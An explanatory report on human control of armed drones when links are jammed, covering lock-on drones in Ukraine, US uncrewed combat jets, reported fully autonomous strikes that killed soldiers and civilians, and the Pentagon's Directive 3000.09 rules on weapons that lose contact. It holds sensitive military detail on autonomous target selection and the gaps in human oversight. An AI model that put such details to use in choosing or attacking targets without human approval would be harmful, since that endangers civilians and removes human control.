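BAE's software flew for the first time in early 2018, in seven live flights over 11 days of real and simulated runs. In the final demonstration, in April 2019, two fighter pilots planned a strike on ground targets with up to 14 uncrewed vehicles while dealing with several enemy air threats, according to BAE Systems' *Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program successfully concludes* (2020). BAE called the event a success but gave no figures for workload, mistakes or delay, so its announcement is weak evidence that two pilots could manage that many vehicles in combat. Other military research later used parts of the software, including the part that decides what information to share when bandwidth is short.

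### When another drone goes silent

Jamming cuts drones off from one another as well as from people. Suppose the plan assigns drone A to attack a radar, and drone B has heard nothing from A for five minutes. A may be on its way, or it may have been shot down. If B attacks the radar as well, the team may waste a weapon, and the two aircraft may get in each other's way. If B leaves the radar alone and A is gone, the radar survives and threatens the crewed aircraft behind them.

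A method called Trust, Refrain and Veto is designed for small, partly isolated teams of drones that lack reliable information about the enemy and about the status and plans of some of their own side. It helps each drone better estimate what its teammates are doing when it cannot hear from them, which increased mission success in simulation. The name suggests that a drone can trust that a silent teammate is still following the plan, refrain from an action that might clash with it, or veto an action that no longer makes sense.

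The method is a sensible way to avoid collisions and duplicated attacks, but it would be a poor substitute for a missing commander, even though in both cases a drone has simply stopped receiving messages. A good guess about A's position is nearly as useful as a message from A, but a good guess that the commander would have approved an attack is still not approval, because the commander hasn't seen the target and has made no decision to answer for. The guess may also be out of date in a way no drone can detect. If the commander calls off the attack and the order reaches A but not B, B may keep acting on the cancelled plan. The simulations reported mission success, which would not fall because of such an attack unless someone counted it as a failure.

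### Cockpit or command centre

The two programmes suggest that the person who approves attacks could be either at a command post far from the drones or in a crewed aircraft flying with them.

| | Commander at a distant post | Pilot flying with the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Link needed to approve an attack | Long-range, often through relays or satellites | Short-range, between aircraft |
| What the person can see | The wider battle, plus whatever the drones' link can carry | The nearby battle through the aircraft's own sensors, plus data from the drones |
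| Likely bottleneck | The capacity of the link | The pilot's attention |
| If the long-range link fails | Cannot approve or stop attacks | Can still do both, with an ageing picture of the wider battle |
| If the links between aircraft fail | Can reach only drones with their own long-range connection | Loses the drones |

Short links are harder to jam. In open air, a radio 20 kilometres away delivers a hundred times the signal power of an identical one 200 kilometres away, so a jammer has to be much stronger or closer to drown it out. This is the main argument for commanding drones from the cockpit of a nearby aircraft. It doesn't always hold, because the pilot of a stealthy aircraft may not want to transmit at all. The pilot can also be shot down, in which case the drones lose that link permanently.

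*Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a trade-off between reacting quickly to nearby events and concentrating forces where the whole campaign needs them. In one of its examples, F-35 fighters and their accompanying drones are sweeping an area for enemy aircraft when the command post learns that enemy fighters are about to attack an important aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post sends the drones to protect that aircraft, and the F-35 pilots carry on with less protection. The pilots could not have known about the threat without the command post.

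CSIS concludes that who directs the drones should depend on the mission. Pilots should direct them where events change fast, provided they have links with high capacity and little delay, and command centres should direct them where the aim is to mass forces. This advice is reasonable when radios work, but jamming may limit the choice. Once the drones in the example have flown hundreds of miles from the F-35s, they are beyond the range of the pilots' links. If the command post then loses its own link, neither the pilots nor the command post can stop an attack. A force that wants a pilot as the fallback has to keep the drones within range of that pilot, which removes some of the flexibility that made them worth having.

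A nearby pilot also has to look at what the link delivers while flying a fighter in combat. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, of the Air Force's acquisition office, warned in December 2026 about "drowning people in the data" once the service has connected everything. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports his remarks and notes that past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. Cropsey wanted decisions about where to point and what to shoot to become largely intuitive for the person in the fight. Operators need simple displays because their performance drops sharply when they are overloaded, but simplifying a display means leaving things out. The pilot may therefore end up in much the same position as the commander on the 50-kilobit link, approving an object that software has selected and summarised. The pilot's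 one advantage is the chance to turn the aircraft's own sensors on the target when something seems wrong.

### Uncrewed wingmen in 2025 and 2026

Cropsey was discussing collaborative combat aircraft, large uncrewed jets that the Air Force plans to fly alongside its fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A that October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). The Air Force has since ordered both into production. It wants the first aircraft in service around the end of the decade and at least 500 by 2032.

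In tests so far, people have controlled drones from the air and from the ground. On 21 October 2025, in a company-funded demonstration, a pilot flying an F-22 fighter controlled an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20, from the cockpit (Breaking Defense, 2025). *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes another General Atomics test, in which a pilot sitting in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to send manoeuvres to an airborne MQ-20 over a beyond-line-of-sight link. With that link, the pilot could equally have been in a command centre. Space War reported that the YFQ-42A has flown a four-hour mission under a single operator on the ground. The test closest to the planned use took place in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat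 Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The pilot gave the drone high-level directions and did not steer it.

Some of these aircraft have also fired missiles. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, a standard American air-to-air missile, at a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert. According to Anduril, quoted in Trevithick's *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026), the software took in a target's track, an operator told the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired. The YFQ-42A made a similar shot with a missile carried inside the aircraft, Stassis (2026) reported in Defense News on 1 December. Other countries had already used physical targets. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma fired at a target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 destroyed one at the Woomera range, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes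 First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025). The organisers supplied the target in all four tests, so no one had to decide quickly whether it was hostile.

The U.S. Air Force promised in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, its announcement of the July shot, that these aircraft will not use weapons autonomously. Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, and that operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, said that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

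Both statements can be true, depending on how wide the parameters are. If a pilot selects one enemy aircraft and allows thirty seconds for the shot, the pilot has approved that attack and the drone only carries it out. If the pilot permits attacks on any hostile aircraft in a given area for the next twenty minutes, the pilot has approved only a type of target, and the drone chooses which aircraft to attack. The Air Force announcement doesn't specify how wide the parameters may be.

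It also doesn't specify what the aircraft does after losing contact. The promise of control "at all times" can't literally hold under jamming. Suppose a pilot orders an attack and the link drops ten seconds before the drone is due to fire. The drone could hold fire until it hears from the pilot again, as Kallberg promised for the earlier DARPA software, or it could complete the attack on the order it already has. A human decided to release the weapon in both cases, but in the second the pilot can't cancel the order if the target turns out to be an airliner. A general Pentagon rule limits what some weapons may attack after losing contact, but it doesn't show how the Air Force has set up these aircraft.

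The requirement for a human decision is also a policy, and a later government could relax it with few changes to the aircraft. The Congressional Research Service has already told members of Congress that future versions may respond to events faster and more effectively than human operators, and that Congress may want to consider the risks and benefits of relying more on autonomy.

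## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after the link is lost

The American announcements do not specify what an uncrewed jet would do if the link dropped seconds before a shot. In Ukraine, both armies already use small drones that complete the attack if the link drops after they have locked on to a target. The pilot chooses the target, and the locked-on drone follows it with its camera and steers towards it without further commands.

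### Why jamming led to this

Many attack drones in this war are cheap quadcopters that carry explosives. Soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones because the pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The video and the steering commands usually travel by radio. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), jammers became standard around command bunkers, artillery and expensive vehicles such as tanks. Pilots therefore tended to lose contact close to the targets they most wanted to hit.

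A radio-controlled drone that loses its link to the pilot usually crashes. Breaking Defense pointed out in March 2025 that a drone may also miss because the pilot is tired, frightened or badly trained, so automating the last stretch of the flight helps even where nobody is jamming. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex on a strike 20 kilometres away against what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

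Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics gives another reason to automate in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), which is that one operator can then control more drones. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, reported that a Russian defence industry source made a similar claim to the news agency TASS. If they are right, a pilot may turn to the next drone as soon as the first has locked on, leaving nobody to watch the first even if its link is intact.

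### One attack in order

In 2025 The New York Times watched a Ukrainian crew attack abandoned warehouses near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. Russian jammers had already defeated two attempts with ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

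| Step | What happened | Who could still change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A surveillance drone spotted signs of a Russian drone team in the warehouses | Anyone in the chain of command |
| Flight | Lipa flew the Bumblebee towards the village | Lipa, by steering it elsewhere |
| Choice of target | Bober checked the picture against a digital map, and the two agreed on one building | Either man, by refusing |
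| Lock-on | Lipa flipped a switch and the drone began its descent | Lipa, if the link held and the drone accepted an override |
| Loss of the link | The drone continued | Nobody on the Ukrainian side |
| Impact | The drone exploded against an outside wall while another drone filmed it | Nobody |

The film did not show whether the explosion had harmed any soldiers, but Lipa expected the Russian team to move.

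Lipa and Bober had looked at the building and agreed to attack it, so a human was in the loop by the usual definition. They also knew as much about the target as they would have with a perfect link. Jamming took away only their chance to react to something new during the descent, such as a person walking up to the door.

In a test in western Ukraine, NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that sells a lock-on module for other firms' drones, had a pilot lock an unarmed drone on to a moving car and take his hands off the controls. The drone dived at the windshield, and just before impact the pilot took over and steered it away. He did this twice, and the link held both times. If jammers around the car had cut the link after lock-on, he would have approved the attack in the same way but been unable to stop it.

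### Twenty seconds without a way to stop

The length of the gap is simple to work out.

Time in which nobody can call the drone off = distance left when the link fails ÷ speed

If a drone locks on to a target 500 metres away, flies at 25 metres a second and loses its link immediately, it flies the last 20 seconds of the attack without a link. If the link fails halfway, it flies the last 10 seconds without one. In 20 seconds, a person on foot covers about 28 metres, enough to walk out of a house and reach a vehicle outside. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres.

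Modules that can guide a drone over a longer distance also allow a longer gap between the pilot's last look at the target and the drone's arrival. Breaking Defense reported in early 2025 that the automated stretch was 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 4 to 40 seconds at 25 metres per second. NORDA's early modules had a range of 400 metres and its fifth version 2,000, so the longest possible gap grew from 16 seconds to 80. The company presents the extra range as an improvement, and it is one for a pilot facing powerful jammers, but it also means that the pilot's last look can be more than a minute old when the drone arrives.

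The speeds and distances below are illustrative.

| Weapon | Longest time with no way to stop it | What a person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Drone locked on at 500 metres, flying at 25 metres a second | 20 seconds | One object |
| Drone locked on at 2,000 metres, same speed | 80 seconds | One object |
| Missile without a recall function, fired from 5 kilometres at 250 metres a second | 20 seconds | One object |
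| Drone that searches alone for 15 minutes | 15 minutes | An area and a type of target |

Armies have long used missiles that nobody can recall, so a 20-second gap in human control is not new. But whoever fires such a missile knows the decision is final, whereas a drone pilot may lock on early, expecting to take over again if something looks wrong, and then find the link gone. Pilots can avoid this mistake by treating every lock-on as final when jammers may be nearby. Drones also have an advantage over these missiles, because the pilot has often just seen the target from a few hundred metres away.

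The comparison also assumes that the drone stays with the object the pilot chose. Mex said that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he marked a point from 2 or 3 kilometres away, it would adjust to the car. This helps when the pilot's aim is slightly off, but when two cars are close together, the software may be selecting which one to hit. At 25 metres a second, the drone takes about 100 seconds to cover that distance, and the software could select the wrong car during that time.

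A drone that searches differs from the missile in the length of the gap, and also because nobody has looked at the vehicle it eventually attacks. In 15 minutes at 25 metres a second, it flies 22.5 kilometres. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that some experts still think such weapons could be safer than ordinary shells and unguided bombs, which cannot react to anything before they land. That is a fair argument for using them instead of artillery, but a poor one for replacing a pilot who would have looked at the target.

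### How common lock-on has become

Drones that could finish an attack after losing their link were rare two years ago. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS could confirm AI guidance in only 10,000 of them, Breaking Defense reported. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale, as quoted in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of such AI systems, some in thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder.

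In 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that more than 70 AI systems were in use against Russian targets and that the government wanted computer vision and AI in every front-line drone (*Smart weapons*). In September, the ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). It gave no starting figure, so the increase could mean a rise from 1% to 10% of all strikes or from 5% to 50%.

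Manufacturers' figures are more specific and harder to check. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukrainian forces used over 200,000 FPV drones a month that year, so 50,000 modules would equip about a week's worth of drones. A brochure for the Bumblebee claimed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and pilots told The New York Times that they had flown thousands more since.

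The New York Times found that at the end of 2025 drones under full human control were "far more abundant" than those with some autonomy, and caused most battlefield wounds. In August 2026 Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, said that a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones had target lock, but that they were not fully autonomous because the operator still chose the target. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 in short-range quadcopters and to 2026 in larger fixed-wing drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Target lock is therefore probably a normal feature by now, although nobody has published the share of attacks that depend on it.

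Russia has developed similar drones. Its Lancet drones used a lock-on function in about a third of attacks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025). The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that the developers of another lock-on drone, the Tyuvik, announced serial production in May 2025 and said that it attacks by itself after an operator has chosen the target.

### How often it works

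The best public test took place in September 2026. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) called it the first on such a scale under a single scenario. Seven makers took part. Under the rules given in Шподарева's *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026), each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Each maker needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their modules for purchase.

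Two hits in three is a low bar. If a module's chance of hitting on each attempt is p, its chance of passing is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

A module that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time has about a 90% chance. If all seven modules hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be about one in sixteen. So the result suggests that the modules usually hit a single moving vehicle. It gives a commander little evidence about whether they would stay on the right vehicle in traffic, which matters more for civilians.

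Makers have claimed a hit rate of 80%, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO Part Three* (2026) gives the same figure for 2026, up from 30–50% at the start of the war. But a captain who introduces new technology in Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle, limited and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Foliage may be one reason, since Euromaidan Press quotes a complaint that finding targets is especially hard in summer.

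These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A skilled pilot may well beat the software when the video is clear, but can't hit a target once the picture is lost. At Borysivka, jammers had stopped two human-piloted drones before the Bumblebee got through. An 80% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much jamming the drones faced. It also counts strikes on whatever object the drone was following, so it would include a hit on a truck that a pilot with a working link would have spared.

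### How far full autonomy has gone

In late 2025 The New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a combat mission, though some came close. The company X-Drone had trained software to find a stationary target, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot. During Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian drones carried by truck close to Russian airbases lost their signal, followed programmed routes and struck designated targets, according to 24 Канал. People had chosen those targets before launch, and the drones did not search for anything that looked like an aircraft.

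In a claim that surfaced in June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters had flown to the front in 2024 in a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Human-piloted drones went to look afterwards, and the conclusion was "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine has no weapons in service that select and attack targets without a person. The claim comes from someone who sells drones, and the deaths were inferred from what the piloted drones showed afterwards. If the claim is true, nobody saw what the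 soldiers were doing when the drones reached them, so nobody can say whether any were wounded or trying to surrender.

The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Kramer, people programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

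This account rests mainly on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined wreckage. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), they found that the drones had cameras and small commercial computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting. The code on one drone's computer showed which types of object that drone was meant to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and the manufacturer, Nvidia, identified them, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could have stopped the drones. The claim that the machine chose the tanks depends on the officials' reading of the code.

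People chose to send the drone to the petrol station, which put civilians in danger before the drone made any automated decisions. With a working link, an operator might have seen the student running and turned the drone away, but a force that sends drones to petrol stations might equally have told the operator to continue.

Russia's long-range Shahed drones are a more doubtful case. On 2 December 2026 an attack on Kyiv and its surroundings killed at least nine people and injured 49. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, said the capital's defences now jam both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones that get through guide themselves and hit the city "practically 'at random'", according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. These drones may still be flying to places that people chose, and random hits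 do not suggest careful selection by a machine. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. If Beskrestnov is right, jamming protected the intended targets but shifted part of the danger to people living nearby.

Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza found no reports of deaths from them. AI's role is less clear in the Hornet, an American-made drone that attacks convoys far behind the front. Zhluktenko says that its operator picks the target over a satellite link, which can drop out in a steep dive. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026) says that reporters were told the drone can identify targets automatically,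 but they could not establish what part AI plays in the decision to strike. The maker would not comment.

### Drones on a cable

Fibre-optic drones stay connected to the pilot through a thin glass cable that unwinds as they fly. The cable carries the picture and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot can watch and steer until impact, and can still turn the drone away in the last second. With a drone that would otherwise have locked on at 500 metres, the pilot keeps control for the final 20 seconds.

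Fibre-optic drones first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region (Sutea, 2026, *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*). They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20% (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The Ukrainian military received 374,000 of them through state contracts in 2025. By April 2026, it had received at least 344,000 more in under four months (Euromaidan Press, 2026, *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*). A Ukrainian platoon commander in the Kharkiv area estimated that 20–30% of the Russian drones his battalion faced were fibre-optic (UNITED24 Media, *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped*). One Russian maker claims that the country produces as many as 50,000 a month.

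Supply is still a problem. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), the head of the Khartiia unit's unmanned systems service said that the state met at most about a third of units' demand. Sharp rises in component prices have also put contracts at risk. Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) gives a range of up to 30 kilometres for newer models, enough to reach Mex's tank but far short of the supply roads that the larger drones attack. Cables also break, and Russian soldiers have brought down at least one drone by cutting its cable with scissors. As with a radio link, someone must decide beforehand whether a drone crashes or completes its attack if its cable is severed.

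A drone guided by cable also needs a pilot's full attention all the way to the target. The pilot has to be within 30 kilometres of that target, in a war where drone pilots have become prime targets. An army short of pilots therefore has a reason to prefer lock-on even if it can get enough cable.

### Whether approval of each attack is finished

Michael Carey argued in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the requirement for a human to approve every lethal attack is "effectively dead". The requirement depends on a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and in his view the war has undermined all three. Because of jamming, the operator's role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. Where links survive, operators report more attacks than they can meaningfully review. Carey accepts that fibre-optic drones and quieter areas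 still allow deliberate approval, but he considers a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions worse than none, because approving a machine's targets in seconds is only a formality. He proposes that commanders make the important decisions before launch instead.

His point about jamming proves less than he wants it to. With ordinary lock-on, a person has approved the particular attack, and jamming removes only the chance to cancel it. American policy would class such a drone as semi-autonomous for much the same reason. Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns lock-on drones, so it shows that operators cannot rely on being able to abort an attack, but they still approve it. A partial safeguard is worse than none only if it makes people careless, since a pilot who turns one drone away from a bus before the link fails still saves the passengers.

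Carey's argument about attention is better supported. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, one interviewee praised a system that sees a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a box when the pilot may not have noticed it. A pilot who then locks on is approving a target the software found, perhaps without being able to tell what it is. This can happen even with a perfect link, so a fibre-optic cable doesn't prevent it unless the pilot takes the time to look.

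People still fly most of these drones, which counts against Carey's view. Valle (2026) wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* in June that pilots still steered them manually towards the target, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for the military. Soldiers have practical reasons to agree, because a drone that picks its own targets near the front could attack friendly troops or be wasted on a decoy or a wreck, and the unit that launched it could not intervene.

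That reluctance will probably not last. Fedorov said in 2025 that Ukraine was trying to encourage "every stage of autonomy", and the tests in Crimea suggest that he meant it. A drone that searches for targets by itself also needs no pilot within range of Russian weapons. That will be a major advantage as long as both armies hunt each other's pilots, even if the drone chooses targets less well than a person would.

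## The US rule on weapons that lose contact

A Ukrainian pilot who locks a drone on to a truck has chosen the target before the link fails, and American policy classifies the weapon on the basis of that choice. The policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2012 version had a rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators, but the 2023 version dropped it. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026.

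### The clause that disappeared

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) divided weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous one is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Designers had to make sure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected.

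A weapon that met the clause could go through the ordinary approval process. One that didn't needed the consent of three senior officials before formal development, and again before being put into operational use. The Pentagon could therefore have built a drone that looked for new targets after losing its link, provided those officials agreed.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has no equivalent sentence. It mentions jamming and degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", which also lists software errors, decoys and human mistakes.

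Other provisions preserve much of the clause's effect. A weapon that selects new targets after losing its link still doesn't fit the definition of semi-autonomous. The 2023 text also requires senior review of weapons with "both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". A drone has both modes if it waits for approval while the link works but finds and attacks targets on its own when the link fails.

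Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", Breaking Defense reported. That description would be fair if the clause had only repeated the definition, but it also gave designers a specific thing to check, namely what the weapon attacks when somebody cuts the link. The definition depends instead on what the weapon is intended to do. If a software fault makes a drone pick a new target during an outage, the drone has arguably broken the 2012 design rule. Under the 2023 text, it is still a semi-autonomous weapon, though one that has failed, and the question is whether its makers had done enough to reduce that risk.

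Other changes in wording also affect a weapon without a link.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, such as one formation of tanks |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to its limits | Stop, or "seek" operator input | Stop, or "obtain" operator input |
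| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |

The newer text is stricter on target groups, area limits and operator input. It is looser on testing, although no test could have guaranteed how a weapon would behave in combat.

### Three drones lose the link

Suppose three armed drones lose contact with their operators before attacking, and each then does what its designers intended. Drone A continues towards the one truck its operator chose. Drone B searches for any of the ten tanks in the formation its operator chose. Drone C finds that its chosen target has gone and attacks a rocket launcher that nobody had selected.

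| Drone | Class under the 2023 text | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A: attacks the chosen truck | Semi-autonomous | No |
| B: attacks any tank in the chosen formation | Semi-autonomous if the tanks still count as a specific target group, otherwise autonomous | Only if autonomous |
| C: attacks a launcher nobody chose | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

Drone A resembles the lock-on drones in Ukraine and the American Switchblade 600. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Nobody can call off such a weapon once the link is lost, but its class stays the same because an operator selected the target.

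Like DARPA's CODE drones in simulation, Drone C engages targets that appear in mid-flight. An armed version would need two reviews, both involving the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, the reviewers must verify that the design keeps attacks within set limits and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any such waiver.

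Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised guns and missiles that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against incoming objects. Jamming makes this exemption harder to apply. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that an operator can stop even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and it lists jamming as a cause of failure. On a strict reading, a gun on an uncrewed ship doesn't qualify if its only operator supervises it by radio. A more lenient reading would require only that the operator can step in while the link works. The wording favours the strict reading, though the directive doesn't address this case.

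The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire, so it probably does not cover a fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies all the way to the target. That exclusion is harder to justify if the drone can also finish the attack on its own after its cable breaks.

A weapon's class also depends on how its users intend to operate it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius, a drone that can carry out an entire mission by itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The same drone could therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the procedures its users follow. When communications are jammed, requiring an operator's approval protects people only if the software does not attack without it.

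### How wide a target group can be

Drone B is the hardest to class. The directive's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of target or a particular model of tank doesn't count. An operator who picks "those ten tanks" has therefore selected a specific group, but a drone ordered to attack "any tank of this model in the valley" is autonomous. So is an uncrewed jet whose pilot has permitted attacks on any hostile aircraft in an area for the next twenty minutes.

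Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they do, and an attack turns out to be unlawful, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

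The delay matters more than it may seem to.

Area to search = π × (speed of the target × time since the last sighting)²

A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be up to 2.5 kilometres away after 5 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes it can be up to 10 kilometres away, and the area is about 314 square kilometres, sixteen times as large. The larger area may also contain another unit's tanks, wrecks, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

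The drone may recognise a tank without being able to tell whether it is one of the ten. In practice, the operator's order then permits an attack on a type of target, any tank within 10 kilometres. The operator could look at each tank and decide if the link were working, but once it is lost, drone B counts as semi-autonomous only because of a selection that it can no longer apply.

The word "discrete" supports a narrower reading, in which a group lasts only as long as the drone can distinguish its members from everything else. The ten tanks would remain a valid group while they drove together along a road, or if sensors tracked each one as they scattered. Once the drone lost track of them, the selection would expire. The directive doesn't state this, but this reading would prevent jamming from widening a narrow order.

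The directive allows some uncertainty. It counts a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that its sensor detects only selected targets when it switches on. This standard is reasonable for a short flight to a known position. But the directive sets no minimum probability, and after a 20-minute flight without contact, even the best tactics may leave that probability low.

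### Asking an operator who cannot answer

A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Suppose an operator gives a drone 20 minutes to find and attack a chosen truck in one valley, and the link fails in minute 8. Losing contact doesn't by itself require the drone to stop. If it finds the truck in the valley in minute 12, it may attack. If it is still searching in minute 20, it needs an operator's permission to continue, and since no operator can answer, it has to stop.

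A drone that sent a request, heard nothing and carried on might have complied with the 2012 wording, but the change from "seek" to "obtain" in 2023 rules this out. If jamming blocks the reply, the policy allows the drone only to end the attack. The directive doesn't specify whether the drone should then return, land or destroy itself.

How strict the duty is depends on the limits the commander sets. If the commander intends a drone to search a whole province for a week, it will rarely reach its limits. The drone must also be able to tell when it has reached them, which a false navigation signal can prevent. The duty also does not cover a danger that the limits don't account for, such as a bus that parks beside the truck in minute 11.

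### Human judgement without a human in the loop

The directive's basic requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This concerns broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explicitly says that a person need not approve each attack, although many readers interpret the requirement that way. In 2018 the American government called "appropriate" a "flexible term", because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation.

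A person can exercise this kind of judgement before launch, so jamming that begins afterwards doesn't breach the requirement. Even drone C might meet it. A commander who sends it against an isolated missile site in a desert, knowing that no civilians live nearby, has judged a good deal about what it may attack. The commander would have judged much less if they had sent the same drone into a town, but the directive sets no minimum amount of judgement.

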